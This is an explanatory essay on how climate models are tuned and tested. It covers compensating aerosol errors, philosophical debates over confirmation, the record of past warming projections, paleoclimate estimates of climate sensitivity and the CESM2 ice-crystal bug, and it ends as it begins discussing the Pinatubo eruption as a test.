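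Real models once showed this pattern. In *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, Kiehl (2007) found that total human forcing differed by a factor of two between models, and that the more sensitive models had the smaller forcing. Most of the difference came from a threefold range in aerosol forcing. In *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, Knutti (2008) found a correlation of about −0.5 between sensitivity and forcing in a newer set of models and thought it unlikely to have arisen by chance. Only 7 of the 23 models included the brightening of clouds by aerosols. Using a simpler model, Knutti calculated that an extra −0.5 watts per square metre of aerosol forcing would spoil the match with observations, and that the average sensitivity would have to rise by at least 2 °C, to 5.2 °C, to restore it. Knutti preferred the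 explanation that the true aerosol effect is fairly small, but if it is large, the match was partly spurious.

In CMIP5 the relation was less clear, and offsetting a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling is harder than the table suggests. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a simple two-layer model to test the alternative they had passed over. With a sensitivity of 7 °C and the original aerosols, the model warmed about 0.5 °C more than the real planet. When they strengthened the aerosol forcing from −0.65 to about −1.5 watts per square metre, the total warming matched observations, but the simulated planet was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Several of the more sensitive CMIP6 models have the same fault. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New study determines Earth's climate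 sensitivity from recent global warming* describes research that takes advantage of the steadier aerosol cooling by estimating sensitivity only from the warming since 1970.

Observations of clouds can also expose a compensating error. A model from a US laboratory in Princeton warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols brightened clouds too much. Tests showed that letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size would have produced a realistic temperature curve, but the size required was smaller than observations support, so the better curve would have depended on less realistic clouds.

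This problem affects studies that attribute warming to human activity less. They look for the pattern of the response to each forcing in space and time, and let the size of the response vary. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that errors in the size of the forcing should therefore not affect the result if the pattern is right. The compensation is thus more of a reason to doubt projections of future warming than to doubt the causes identified for past warming.

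### Verification and confirmation

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz had argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where the premises contain everything relevant. A model of nature always needs inputs that nobody has fully measured, such as the aerosol forcing, and different combinations of inputs and formulas can produce the same output. If the output matches the data, the model may be right, or two errors may have cancelled. They also objected to the word "validated", because the public takes it to mean that a model is reliable when it may only mean that nobody has found a fault.

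They did allow that a match can confirm a model, meaning that it makes the model more probable, and that many matches of different kinds confirm it more than a single match does. So their conclusion is less drastic than it sounds. Hardly any theory in empirical science could pass their test for verification, and the practical question is how much a particular match confirms a model.

Many climate scientists have answered that it provides none if the modellers used the same data for tuning. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, dispute this. They start with a straight line, y = αt + β, plus random error, where α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. That gives sixteen versions of the model. In Bayesian reasoning, data E favour version A over version B if they are more probable given A:

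Pr(E | A) / Pr(E | B) > 1

Tuning the line means finding which of its sixteen versions makes the data most probable. The same comparison confirms that version against the other fifteen, so using the same data for both is legitimate.

The philosopher John Worrall has suggested a narrower objection, that data used to choose a version of a model may support that version but not the general model behind it. Steele and Werndl reply that such data can support the general model too. Suppose that one general model has ten equally plausible settings, five of which reproduce the observed warming, while only one of a rival's ten equally plausible settings does. After tuning, both match the warming perfectly, but the data are still five times as probable under the first model because five times as many of its settings reproduce them.

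The same reasoning shows when a tuned match is weak evidence. The Hamburg modellers could roughly halve their model's sensitivity with one parameter, so they could have matched a wide range of temperature records, and the match is little evidence for the model's cloud physics. It is better evidence about the settings, because with that model's weak aerosol cooling, a sensitivity of 2.8 °C fits the record and 7 °C does not. The philosopher Mathias Frisch takes a middle position that suits this case. He holds that a match without tuning is stronger evidence, because it gives more reason to think that the model represents the important processes correctly.

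Steele and Werndl concede that strong claims of confirmation are often unwarranted, but they give reasons other than double use. Past data may be a poor guide to a different future, and nobody can list all the models that might be true. Showing that the data favour one model over another is much easier than showing that they favour it over every alternative, including those nobody has thought of yet.

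### Adequacy for a purpose

Wendy Parker, in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modeling* (2009), argued that it makes little sense to confirm a climate model as a whole, because everyone knows that parts of it are false. In HadCM3, a widely used British model, the Andes are about two kilometres too low. Scientists can instead confirm that a model is adequate for a stated purpose. Steele and Werndl give the example of a model that is adequate for predicting the change in global temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 °C, under a given emissions scenario. The error in the Andes' height may have little effect on that prediction but make the model useless for predicting rainfall in Peru.

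Scientists still have to decide which past data are relevant to a model's purpose and how closely the model should match them. Past rainfall is relevant to a temperature prediction only if they understand how the two are connected. The philosopher Joel Katzav points out that scientists often rely on climate models to decide what sort of match would count as evidence, which comes close to assuming what the match is supposed to show.

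A good fit with the past does not by itself support a projection, because errors that cancel today may not cancel when there is twice as much carbon dioxide. In *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections* (2017), Christoph Baumberger, Reto Knutti and Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn argue that scientists also need background knowledge from physics that gives them reason to think the model represents the processes that will matter in the future, and that those processes will keep working in the same way. Agreement between different models also helps.

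The adjustments made in Hamburg show the difference. Mauritsen and Roeckner could explain why faster mixing in the plumes lowers the sensitivity, and other researchers' work on shallow clouds supported their explanation. They also found that raising the humidity threshold for clouds higher in the atmosphere made tropical land wetter, which the model needed, but they did not know why it had this effect. Both adjustments improved the fit, but only the first comes with a reason to expect it to still work in a warmer climate.

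Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith are more pessimistic. *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) describes "model-land" as a place where the model is perfect and every question about it has a definite answer. If 90% of a model's runs warm by less than 4 °C, that implies a 90% chance for the real planet only if the model has no important error, and more runs cannot reveal whether it has one. Thompson and Smith see two ways out. One is to test the model repeatedly against outcomes that its builders did not know. Weather forecasters can do this every day, but modelling centres replace a climate model within several years, long before anyone can check its projection for 2100. The other is for experts to judge openly how far the model may be wrong. The IPCC did this in 2013 when it called it "extremely likely" (above 95%) that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950, although the Stanford Encyclopedia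 of Philosophy notes that the studies taken at face value could have supported "virtually certain" (above 99%).

### The modellers' reply

Gavin Schmidt and Steven Sherwood, who both work with climate models, argue in *A practical philosophy of complex climate modelling* (2015) that modellers reason much as laboratory scientists do. Modellers make a prediction, test it against data they didn't use to build or tune the model, and become more or less confident depending on the result. They should compare the model's prediction with a cruder one, such as that temperatures will stay the same. A model that misses the observed warming by 0.1 °C has been useful if the assumption of no change misses it by 0.5 °C, and nobody has to decide whether the model is true.

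This reply is strong where such tests exist. Manabe and Wetherald's prediction that the stratosphere would cool passed one, since they had no satellite record to tune to. Later projections of surface temperature provide another test. The reply is weaker for twentieth-century warming, which every modeller has seen. Knutti accepts this and writes that the observed warming should count as a constraint on the models, no longer as an independent check. He finds nothing wrong with that, so long as people read the projections as conditional on past warming. Hourdin and colleagues go further and call some compensation of errors "probably unavoidable and desirable for current models", because the energy balance has to be right within a few tenths of a watt per square metre.

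The critics have also conceded a good deal. Oreskes argued in 2007 that the case for human-caused warming meets several standards of reliable science, including correct, non-trivial predictions, and that its central idea came from physics before there were any climate models. Steele, Werndl, Thompson and their co-authors state outright in their Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that they do not endorse climate scepticism. The first exit from model-land is the same test that Schmidt and Sherwood recommend.

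Researchers still disagree about how much a model's success against past data shows about its projections. Every out-of-sample test against thermometer or satellite records has covered a period when carbon dioxide was at or below its present level. If the plumes and humidity thresholds in the models behave much the same at 558 parts per million, twice the preindustrial level, those successes are good evidence about the effects of a doubling. Modellers have physical reasons to expect this of some parameterisations, but for others their only evidence is the fit to existing observations.

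## How past projections turned out

Modellers have published projections of global warming since 1970, and the oldest now have decades of temperatures to check them against. This is an out-of-sample test, because modellers could not have tuned their models to temperatures that had not yet been measured. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections with observations from the year each was published to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. A search for papers that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind them found 14 of these projections, in eleven papers from 1970 to 1993. The other three are the main projection from each of the first three IPCC reports.

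A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed warming trends included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Of the other seven, four overestimated warming and three underestimated it.

### Warming per unit of forcing

A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to forcing or because the modeller guessed the forcing wrongly. Most of the old projections assumed too much carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. That is a mistake about economies and governments, and it tells us nothing about clouds or oceans. To set it aside, Hausfather and colleagues calculated an implied transient climate response for each model and for the real planet:

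implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide (3.7 watts per square metre), and ΔT and ΔF are the warming and the change in human forcing over the period. Suppose a model warms by 0.9 °C as its forcing rises by 1.5 watts per square metre, while the planet warms by 0.6 °C as the real forcing rises by 1.0. The model overestimates the warming by 50%, but both ratios are 0.6 °C per watt per square metre. Multiplying by F₂ₓ gives the same implied TCR of 2.2 °C, so the error came from the modeller's emissions assumptions rather than the physics.

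The energy budget shows why this works. While the planet is warming, ΔT = F/(κ − λ), where F is the forcing, κ describes how fast the ocean takes up heat, and λ is the feedback parameter. Dividing by F leaves 1/(κ − λ), which has no emissions term. The equation holds only if forcing changes slowly. A volcanic eruption changes it within months, much faster than temperatures can respond, so the calculation leaves out forcing from volcanoes and the sun.

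On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The correction requires knowing the real forcing, and the aerosol part of that is uncertain. The two invented models in the earlier table both warmed by 0.8 °C, with implied TCRs of 1.8 and 2.5 °C. The second model would fail if researchers knew that aerosol forcing was −1.0 watts, but both pass while −1.5 remains possible. Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty by using 1,000 estimates of past forcing with each of five temperature records.

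They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than assuming no change. A score of 0.5 means roughly half the error of a projection of no warming. The average score was 0.69 for both warming over time and implied TCR. More projections passed the implied TCR test even though the average scores were the same, probably in part because uncertainty about the forcing makes that test easier to pass.

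### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published projections from one of the first three-dimensional climate models used to make them, and the results featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. They ran the model under three scenarios: A was a high extreme, B was "perhaps the most plausible", and C assumed drastic cuts in emissions. The trends in the table come from RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, and the other figures come from Hausfather and colleagues, whose comparison ends in 2017.

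| | Growth of forcing | Warming since 1984 (°C per decade) | Skill, warming over time | Skill, implied TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 97% faster than actual | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Scenario B | 27% faster than actual | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Scenario C | Almost none after 2000 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Observed | | 0.23 | | |

Scenario A warmed far too much because its forcing grew at nearly twice the real rate. Per watt, it did well.

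Scenario B overestimated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, mostly because of excess methane and halocarbons (industrial gases, some of which governments restricted to protect the ozone layer). Its carbon dioxide was close to the real concentration. The excess forcing explains only part of the overshoot, since dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves about 21% too much warming per unit of forcing. Some of that remainder arises because the model's figures are for air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature for the oceans, which makes model trends about 7% higher. The rest is within the uncertainty, but the model was probably somewhat too sensitive.

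Scenario C had the best score of the three on warming over time but failed on implied TCR. All three scenarios came from the same model, so the physics cannot be right in A and B and wrong in C. The problem is the implied TCR measure, because after 2000 the forcing (ΔF) in Scenario C hardly changed, but the temperature (ΔT) kept rising as the simulated ocean caught up with earlier forcing.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected to the favourable verdict in a comment on *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), a post by Gavin Schmidt, one of the paper's co-authors. Pielke argued that a fair test would score the temperatures in the scenario that turned out closest to reality, which was A or B. By that test, he thought, Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He also thought it laughable to call the 1988 projection and the next four IPCC projections all correct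 when they disagreed with each other.

The second complaint can be answered, because projections that assume different forcings can differ in total warming and still agree on the warming per watt of forcing. The first is partly right. Someone who had used Scenario B to plan a sea wall would have expected 50% more warming than occurred, and knowing that wrong assumptions about methane and halocarbons were partly to blame would have been little help. Hausfather and colleagues test whether the models respond correctly to forcing, and the models' record on that is better than the record of the projections people had at the time.

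### Two other failures and some lucky successes

Besides Scenario C, two projections failed on implied TCR. In 1971 Rasool and Schneider got a response that was much too low. Schmidt explains that they had mainly left out the absorption of sunlight by water vapour and stratospheric cooling, which strengthens the forcing. Schneider identified the errors in 1975 and redid the calculation with Thompson in 1981. The 1981 version scored 0.82 on implied TCR, compared with 0.42 for the 1971 version.

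J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection erred in the opposite direction. Like several models of that decade, it assumed that the atmosphere immediately reaches balance with any new forcing, with no ocean to delay the warming. It also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide. The response was too strong and the forcing too weak, and these errors nearly cancelled, so the projection scored 0.91 for warming over time, the second-best result of all. Projections by Manabe (1970), Benson (1970) and Broecker (1975) had the same two errors to a lesser degree. Broecker seems to have recognized this, and in 2017 he published an article called *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*.

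The early projections are still impressive, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for some decades. Extending that trend would have meant predicting more cooling, but the modellers used physics and correctly predicted warming. Later successes are less surprising, because the warming was visible by the mid-1990s and extending the trend would also have beaten an assumption of no change.

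Only four of the 17 projections came directly from three-dimensional simulations, and three of those were Hansen's scenarios. The other 13 came from much simpler energy-balance models, most of which took their climate sensitivity from a larger model or from a model of a single column of air. The record is therefore strong evidence for the energy budget and for a sensitivity near the values those models used, but much weaker evidence for the cloud formulas in modern climate models.

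### The record up to 2026

Warming has sped up since the period Hausfather and colleagues examined. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate that human-induced warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C, and that it grew by 0.27 °C per decade over 2016–2025. They attribute the high rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and weaker cooling from aerosols. Two of their three methods for separating human influence from internal variability use CMIP simulations, so these figures are not a fully independent check on the models.

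The raw observations show slightly faster warming, at 0.30 °C per decade. In 2021 the IPCC projected between 0.16 and 0.36 °C per decade for roughly this period under a middle scenario, so the observed rate is in the upper part of that range. Other estimates are higher, such as Foster and Rahmstorf's rate of about 0.35 °C per decade since 2015, according to Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026).

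Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026) forecast about 1.52 °C of warming for 2026 as a whole and gave a 67% chance of a new record in the average of six datasets. The chance ranged from under 20% in one dataset to 97% in another. In *Comparing climate models with observations*, published by Skeptical Science, Hausfather reports that the average of the CMIP6 models passes 1.5 °C around 2025, while the averages for CMIP3, CMIP5 and a version of CMIP6 without the most sensitive models pass it around 2030. At face value, the 2026 forecast fits the full set of CMIP6 models better than the other three.

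One El Niño year is poor evidence for that. In January, Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* forecast about 1.4 °C for 2026. By July the odds of a record-warm year had risen from 7% to 35%, and Hausfather's July edition of *State of the climate* attributed about 84% of the increase to stronger El Niño forecasts. Human-induced warming is a better guide. It was 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade, so it should be about 1.4 °C this year and reach 1.5 °C around 2030, as in the older models and the filtered set.

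Longer trends are also inconclusive. Since 1970 the average CMIP6 model has warmed nearly 25% faster than the planet, the average CMIP5 model about 10% faster, and the average CMIP3 model at almost exactly the same rate. But over the past 15 years the planet has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade, faster than in 95% of CMIP5 runs. Hausfather thinks internal variability quite likely explains some of this, since 2011 had a strong La Niña (the cool counterpart of El Niño) and 2024 an El Niño. He says it is too early to tell how much of the faster warming will last.

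From 1998 to 2012 the planet seemed to warm more slowly than models projected, and some people concluded that the models were too sensitive. Part of the gap came from an uncorrected switch from ship to buoy measurements, and much of the rest came from internal variability. Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that Gergana Gyuleva of ETH Zurich and colleagues now argue that natural variability held warming down throughout 1981–2014. If they are right, scientists who compared models with those decades judged the more sensitive ones too harshly. Gyuleva says the finding needs confirmation from other evidence.

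### Where the models were wrong

A projection of average global warming can be right even when the regional projections behind it are wrong, because too much warming in one place offsets too little in another. Even a simple split between land and ocean shows a discrepancy. Forster and colleagues find that land has warmed about 1.75 times as much as the ocean since the late nineteenth century, while CMIP6 models project a ratio of 1.5 for the end of this century, with a range of 1.4 to 1.7. The disagreement is mild, because the periods differ and the ratio since 2020 falls within the models' range.

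The models' error in the Southern Ocean is more serious. Wodne Sprawy's *Precipitation and melting Antarctic ice are cooling the Southern Ocean* recounts that between 1979 and 2015 the ocean's surface cooled and the sea ice around Antarctica grew, while CMIP6 models simulated warming water. Sigmond and Fyfe found in 2014 that every model in the previous generation, CMIP5, lost Antarctic sea ice when given the observed changes in ozone and greenhouse gases. *Ice Melt, Sea Level Rise and Superstorms* (2016), which cites their result, proposed that the models were missing fresh water from melting ice.

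Fresh water is lighter than salt water, so it stays on top and keeps the warmer water below from mixing upwards. The surface then cools and freezes more easily. Researchers at Stanford University used simulations from 17 climate models to estimate how much the ocean surface in each would have cooled if the model had included the fresh water that actually entered the ocean. The missing water explained up to 60% of the mismatch between simulated and observed surface temperatures from 1990 to 2021 (Stanford, 2025).

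That leaves at least 40% to explain. CICOES's *Postdoc experience*, from a research institute at the University of Washington, lists other possible causes, including wind changes caused by the thinning ozone layer and natural swings in deep ocean mixing that most models do not resolve. None of them fully explains the failure. The CMIP models also miss a larger pattern of cooling that extends from the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean to the eastern tropical Pacific.

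Antarctic sea ice has since shrunk. It set record lows in 2023, and in 2026 it had its third-lowest winter peak and spent almost all of the first half of the year below its 1979–2010 range. This is little evidence that the models were right, because they simulated shrinking ice during the decades when it grew. *Sea ice trends in climate models* (2016) found that simulations reproduced the observed sea ice trends only when they got global warming wrong, a compensating error of the kind that tuning can produce.

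The results are better for the Arctic. RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons* summarises how the simulated trend in sea ice went from much too stable to about right over several generations of CMIP. The newer models had an advantage, because their developers had already seen the ice retreat.

Models also overestimate warming in the air several kilometres above the tropics. The lapse rate feedback means that this air should warm more than the surface, but in the models it warms too much. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Roy Spencer compared 39 models with weather balloons, satellites and reanalyses, and every model warmed faster than all three. Spencer is a long-standing critic of climate models, but his choice of comparison can't easily explain why all 39 erred in the same direction.

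Some of the excess warming probably starts at the surface. If a model warms the tropical Pacific where the real ocean cooled, condensation carries the extra heat upwards and magnifies it. Po-Chedley and colleagues, in a 2022 paper that RealClimate cites, found that internal variability and the assumed forcings both affect the size of the gap between models and observations. The measurements are also uncertain. Carbon Brief notes that one satellite record shows the lowest layer of the atmosphere worldwide warming about as fast as the surface since the early 2000s, while two others show it warming considerably more slowly. These explanations reduce the gap, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

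Models do worst on rainfall. Besides producing the spurious second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific, they make the Amazon too dry, according to a 2019 review by Eyring and colleagues that a reader quoted under Schmidt's post. Projected changes in rainfall are also hard to check because the observations disagree with each other. Forster and colleagues found little consistency between four datasets of rainfall over land. They cite an estimate that only 13.4% of the world's land has enough monitoring to meet WMO's requirements for annual totals.

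### What a slow rise in forcing can test

All the successes are projections of one quantity, the Earth's average surface temperature, over periods when forcing grew fairly steadily. Most of the 17 projections assumed forcing growth within 1.3 times the real rate. When forcing grows fairly steadily, the projected temperature depends on κ and λ only through the difference between them, and two planets with quite different values of κ and λ can have the same difference.

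Suppose one planet has a κ of 0.8 and a λ of −1.3, and the other has a κ of 1.2 and a λ of −0.9. For both, κ − λ is 2.1 and the implied TCR is 1.8 °C, so they would have warmed equally since 1970, and any projection that matched one would have matched the other. But their equilibrium climate sensitivities are 2.8 °C and 4.1 °C, because the deep ocean delays more of the second planet's eventual warming. Measurements of ocean heat help to distinguish the two planets. Surface temperature alone would do so only if forcing stopped growing, as it did in Hansen's Scenario C but never has on the real planet.

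## Ancient climates and volcanic eruptions as tests

In the distant past there were long periods when forcing held roughly steady and the ocean caught up with it. The imbalance N was then close to zero, so the energy budget reduces to

λ = −F/ΔT

A researcher who knows how far the forcing and the temperature differed from their preindustrial values can therefore calculate λ without knowing κ. The differences were also large. The last ice age was several degrees colder than 1850, and about 50 million years ago the planet was more than 10 °C warmer.

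### How shells, ice and mud record temperature

Foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures, build chalky shells and sink to the seabed when they die. The shells contain a little magnesium, and its share rises by roughly 9% for each degree the water warms. A laboratory can date a layer of mud, measure the magnesium in its shells and calculate how warm the sea was. Climate scientists call such indirect evidence a *proxy*. Fats from microbe membranes in the same mud give another estimate of sea temperature, and pollen gives an estimate of land temperature.

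Polar ice is better still, because its bubbles contain old air. Researchers can directly measure the carbon dioxide in them, as far back as 800,000 years. The bubbles also record the ocean's temperature, because cold water dissolves more of the inert gases and leaves less in the air. *Global ocean cooling of 2.3°C during the last glacial maximum* (Seltzer, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) used this method and found that the ocean as a whole was 2.27 °C colder at that time than before industrialisation, with a standard error of 0.46 °C.

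Single sites are much less precise. In *Paleoclimate data provide constraints on climate models' large-scale response to past CO2* (2024), Lunt, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues assumed an error of ±5 °C for any record whose original publication gave none. Averaging many sites reduces random errors but not shared biases. For the Eocene, the warm period about 50 million years ago, proxies suggest that polar seas warmed 12 °C more than tropical ones. Without the sites in the southwest Pacific, the figure drops to 4 °C. The organisms there may have grown mostly in summer, or the formula for converting microbial fats into temperatures may fail in very warm water. For periods older than the ice cores, researchers also have to estimate carbon dioxide indirectly.

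Researchers estimate a global average from scattered sites by starting with a wide spread of simulated climates and adjusting them towards the proxies, giving more weight to the more reliable records. This resembles the reanalysis behind modern temperature datasets. In regions without proxies, the "observed" ancient climate therefore comes largely from a model.

### Estimating sensitivity from an ice age

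At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. The air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 280 before industrialisation. In 2021 the IPCC estimated the cooling at 5 to 7 °C. Lunt and colleagues think this range may be too narrow, because a later reconstruction found 4.5 °C.

The fall in carbon dioxide amounts to 0.56 of a halving. If it had caused all of a 6 °C cooling, a full doubling would cause nearly 11 °C of warming. But the ice sheets also cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight. Equilibrium climate sensitivity leaves out changes in ice sheets, so their effect has to count as a forcing here, along with several others. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, use −3.2 watts per square metre for ice sheets and lower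 seas, −1.1 for vegetation, −1.0 for dust and −0.85 for methane and nitrous oxide. They take 4.0 watts as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, a little above the earlier figure of 3.7, because they include the atmosphere's rapid adjustments. The lower carbon dioxide then contributes about −2.2, and the total is −8.4. So

λ = −(−8.4)/(−6) = −1.4, and ECS = 4.0/1.4 = 2.9 °C

The forcing is the less certain input, partly because nobody measured the dust or the vegetation. Cooling of 5 °C would give a sensitivity of 2.4 °C, and cooling of 7 °C would give 3.3 °C. Changing the forcing by one standard error either way would give a wider range, from 2.3 °C at −10.4 watts per square metre to 3.8 °C at −6.4.

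### Estimating sensitivity from a warm period

The mid-Pliocene, 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, is the most recent time when carbon dioxide was near its present level. In *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) use 375 parts per million as the central value for carbon dioxide then. That is less than today's 427, yet the planet was about 4.1 °C warmer than in preindustrial times. Earlier assessments had put the warming at 3 °C.

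Greenhouse gases contributed about 2.2 watts per square metre of forcing. Smaller ice sheets on Greenland and West Antarctica, more vegetation in the far north and different coastlines contributed about 1.7. The total of 3.9 gives a λ of −0.95 and an ECS of 4.2 °C, well above the ice-age estimate. One group had inferred an ECS of 4.8 °C from the same temperatures.

### Why the past may mislead

These estimates assume that λ was the same then as it is for carbon dioxide today, but λ may depend on how warm the planet already is. Recent assessments assumed that warmer climates are somewhat more sensitive, in which case estimates from the ice age would be slightly too low. Ancient climates also had thousands of years to settle, so they can't be used to estimate how fast the planet warms.

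The ice sheets also complicate the comparison with carbon dioxide, because the planet's response to warming depends on where the warming occurs. When the western tropical Pacific warms, rising air carries the heat high into the atmosphere, which loses much of it to space. Warming at higher latitudes stays nearer the surface and thins out low clouds, which lets in more sunlight. The northern ice sheets cooled the North Pacific and North Atlantic especially, so low clouds spread there and added to the cooling. Carbon dioxide acts on the climate much more evenly.

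Cooper and colleagues measured this "pattern effect" with five atmosphere models. They gave each model the sea temperatures and sea ice of the ice age, then those expected after carbon dioxide doubles. They kept every forcing fixed, so F was zero and the change in N divided by the change in temperature gave λ. For doubled carbon dioxide, λ was lower (further from zero) than for the ice age by about 0.37, with a standard error of 0.23. They later studied the Pliocene, which had extra warming in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean, and also found 0.37, with a standard error of 0.32. The table shows the effect of these corrections on the two estimates.

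| | Last Glacial Maximum | Mid-Pliocene |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 190 | 375 |
| Temperature change (°C) | −6 | +4.1 |
| Forcing (W/m²) | −8.4 | +3.9 |
| λ at the time | −1.4 | −0.95 |
| ECS without correction (°C) | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| λ for carbon dioxide today | −1.77 | −1.32 |
| ECS with correction (°C) | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The published calculations also allow for errors in every input. From the ice age alone, the 2024 study gives a median of 2.4 °C and a 90% range of 1.4–5.0 °C. Adding other evidence narrows the range to 2.1–4.1 °C, and the 2026 Pliocene correction lowers the top to 4.0 °C. The IPCC's 2021 range extended to 5 °C. Under a middle path of emissions, the correction lowers the top of the 90% range for warming in 2081–2100 from 3.5 to 3.2 °C.

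The reduced upper bound depends partly on the starting assumption about which values are likely. Cooper and colleagues begin by treating all values of λ as equally likely. If they instead treat all values of ECS up to 20 °C as equally likely, the 2026 range extends to 4.6 °C. A more basic worry is that they rely on the models' uncertain cloud formulas to calculate how clouds respond to a pattern of warming. For the main reconstructions, the correction had the same sign in all five models. The sign reversed in one model when the researchers used an extreme set of ice-age temperatures in which much of the Southern Ocean was warmer than today, although evidence from sediments and ice makes that unlikely.

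The correction also assumes that today's ice sheets stay in place. If West Antarctica lost its ice, the clouds might amplify warming as they did in the Pliocene.

### A model that was too hot and too cold

CESM2, a climate model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), reproduced twentieth-century warming well and matched many modern observations better than its predecessor. For example, its clouds over the Southern Ocean contained a more realistic amount of supercooled water (liquid water below 0 °C). But its ECS was 5.3 °C, compared with 4.2 °C for an earlier version, CESM1.2, according to UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive to carbon dioxide*.

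The increase had a credible physical explanation. When a cold cloud warms, some of its ice turns into liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so limit the warming. A cloud that is already mostly liquid has less ice to convert, so this effect is weaker. Modellers who corrected the excess ice in older models therefore expected sensitivity to rise. Nothing in the modern record showed that it had risen too far.

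In 2020, Jiang Zhu and co-workers simulated the Eocene with the climate model CESM2, and the result was too hot. An earlier version, CESM1.2, had simulated the same period remarkably well. They then used CESM2 to simulate the ice age, and it cooled by more than 11 °C, roughly twice what the proxies indicate. Errors in the proxies could hardly explain both results, because the true Eocene would have to be warmer than the proxies indicate and the true ice age colder.

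To find the fault, Zhu's group replaced the new cloud schemes with older ones, one at a time, and simulated the ice age again. They used a coarser grid to save computing time and did not change any tuning parameters in these runs.

| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years (°C) | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| New cloud schemes | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Older turbulence and shallow convection | 8.9 | 6.2 |
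| Older cloud microphysics (droplets and crystals) | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Older formation of ice crystals | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| New schemes, cap on crystals removed | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| New schemes, cap removed, shorter time step | 6.4 | 4.0 |

The cap in the last two rows was a line of code that limited the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Developers had added a better scheme for forming crystals but had not updated the cap to match. The scheme could still add ice, but only by making existing crystals bigger, so they fell out of the cloud too fast. Removing the cap alone produced too many crystals, around ten times the observed number in some places. Zhu's group then shortened the time step for the cloud calculations from 600 seconds to 75, which reduced the number of crystals and weakened the cloud feedback further.

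The corrected model has an ECS of 3.9 °C and still reproduces twentieth-century warming. Aerosols affect clouds about 20% less in it than in the original. This suggests that the original reproduced that warming partly because strong aerosol cooling offset the effect of its high sensitivity. I know of no clearer case of a test against an ancient climate revealing a model error that twentieth-century warming had not revealed.

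Zhu's group chose the new version partly for its ice-age climate, so the ice age can no longer serve as an independent test of it. Even then, the new version's eventual ice-age cooling would be about 7.3 °C, slightly more than the proxy range of 4.4 to 6.8 °C that they used. But they repaired an inconsistency in the code that another team had already noticed while studying Arctic clouds, and this is a better reason for a change than a closer fit. They understand the effect of the time step less well. Several other versions also gave an acceptable ice age, so the test could rule out the original model but could not identify the right replacement.

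### Very high and very low sensitivities

Lunt and colleagues tested other models for the same problem, using the ice age, the Pliocene and the Eocene. In the Eocene, carbon dioxide was around 1,500 parts per million and there were no ice sheets. Models with an ECS above 5 °C tended to simulate too much temperature change, and those with an ECS below 2 °C too little. Both groups could reproduce the warming since 1850, so the ancient climates distinguished between them better than thermometer records did.

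The average of the latest models fell within the observed range for the ice age, the Pliocene and the Eocene, which together span about 20 °C. Individual models did worse, with 78% missing the range for the ice age, 65% for the Pliocene and 29% for the Eocene. The average therefore succeeds partly because errors cancel between models, and a moderate ECS does not guarantee that a model will match the observations. The evidence against extreme ECS values is also limited, since few modelling centres simulate these periods and CESM2 was the only model with runs for all three as well as the modern record. More evidence may follow, because *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark, includes ancient climates.

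### The forecast after Pinatubo

Modellers who simulate an ice age already know roughly how cold it was. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991, they had a chance to publish a prediction before the outcome was known. The volcano put 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze of acid droplets that reflected sunlight. James Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*.

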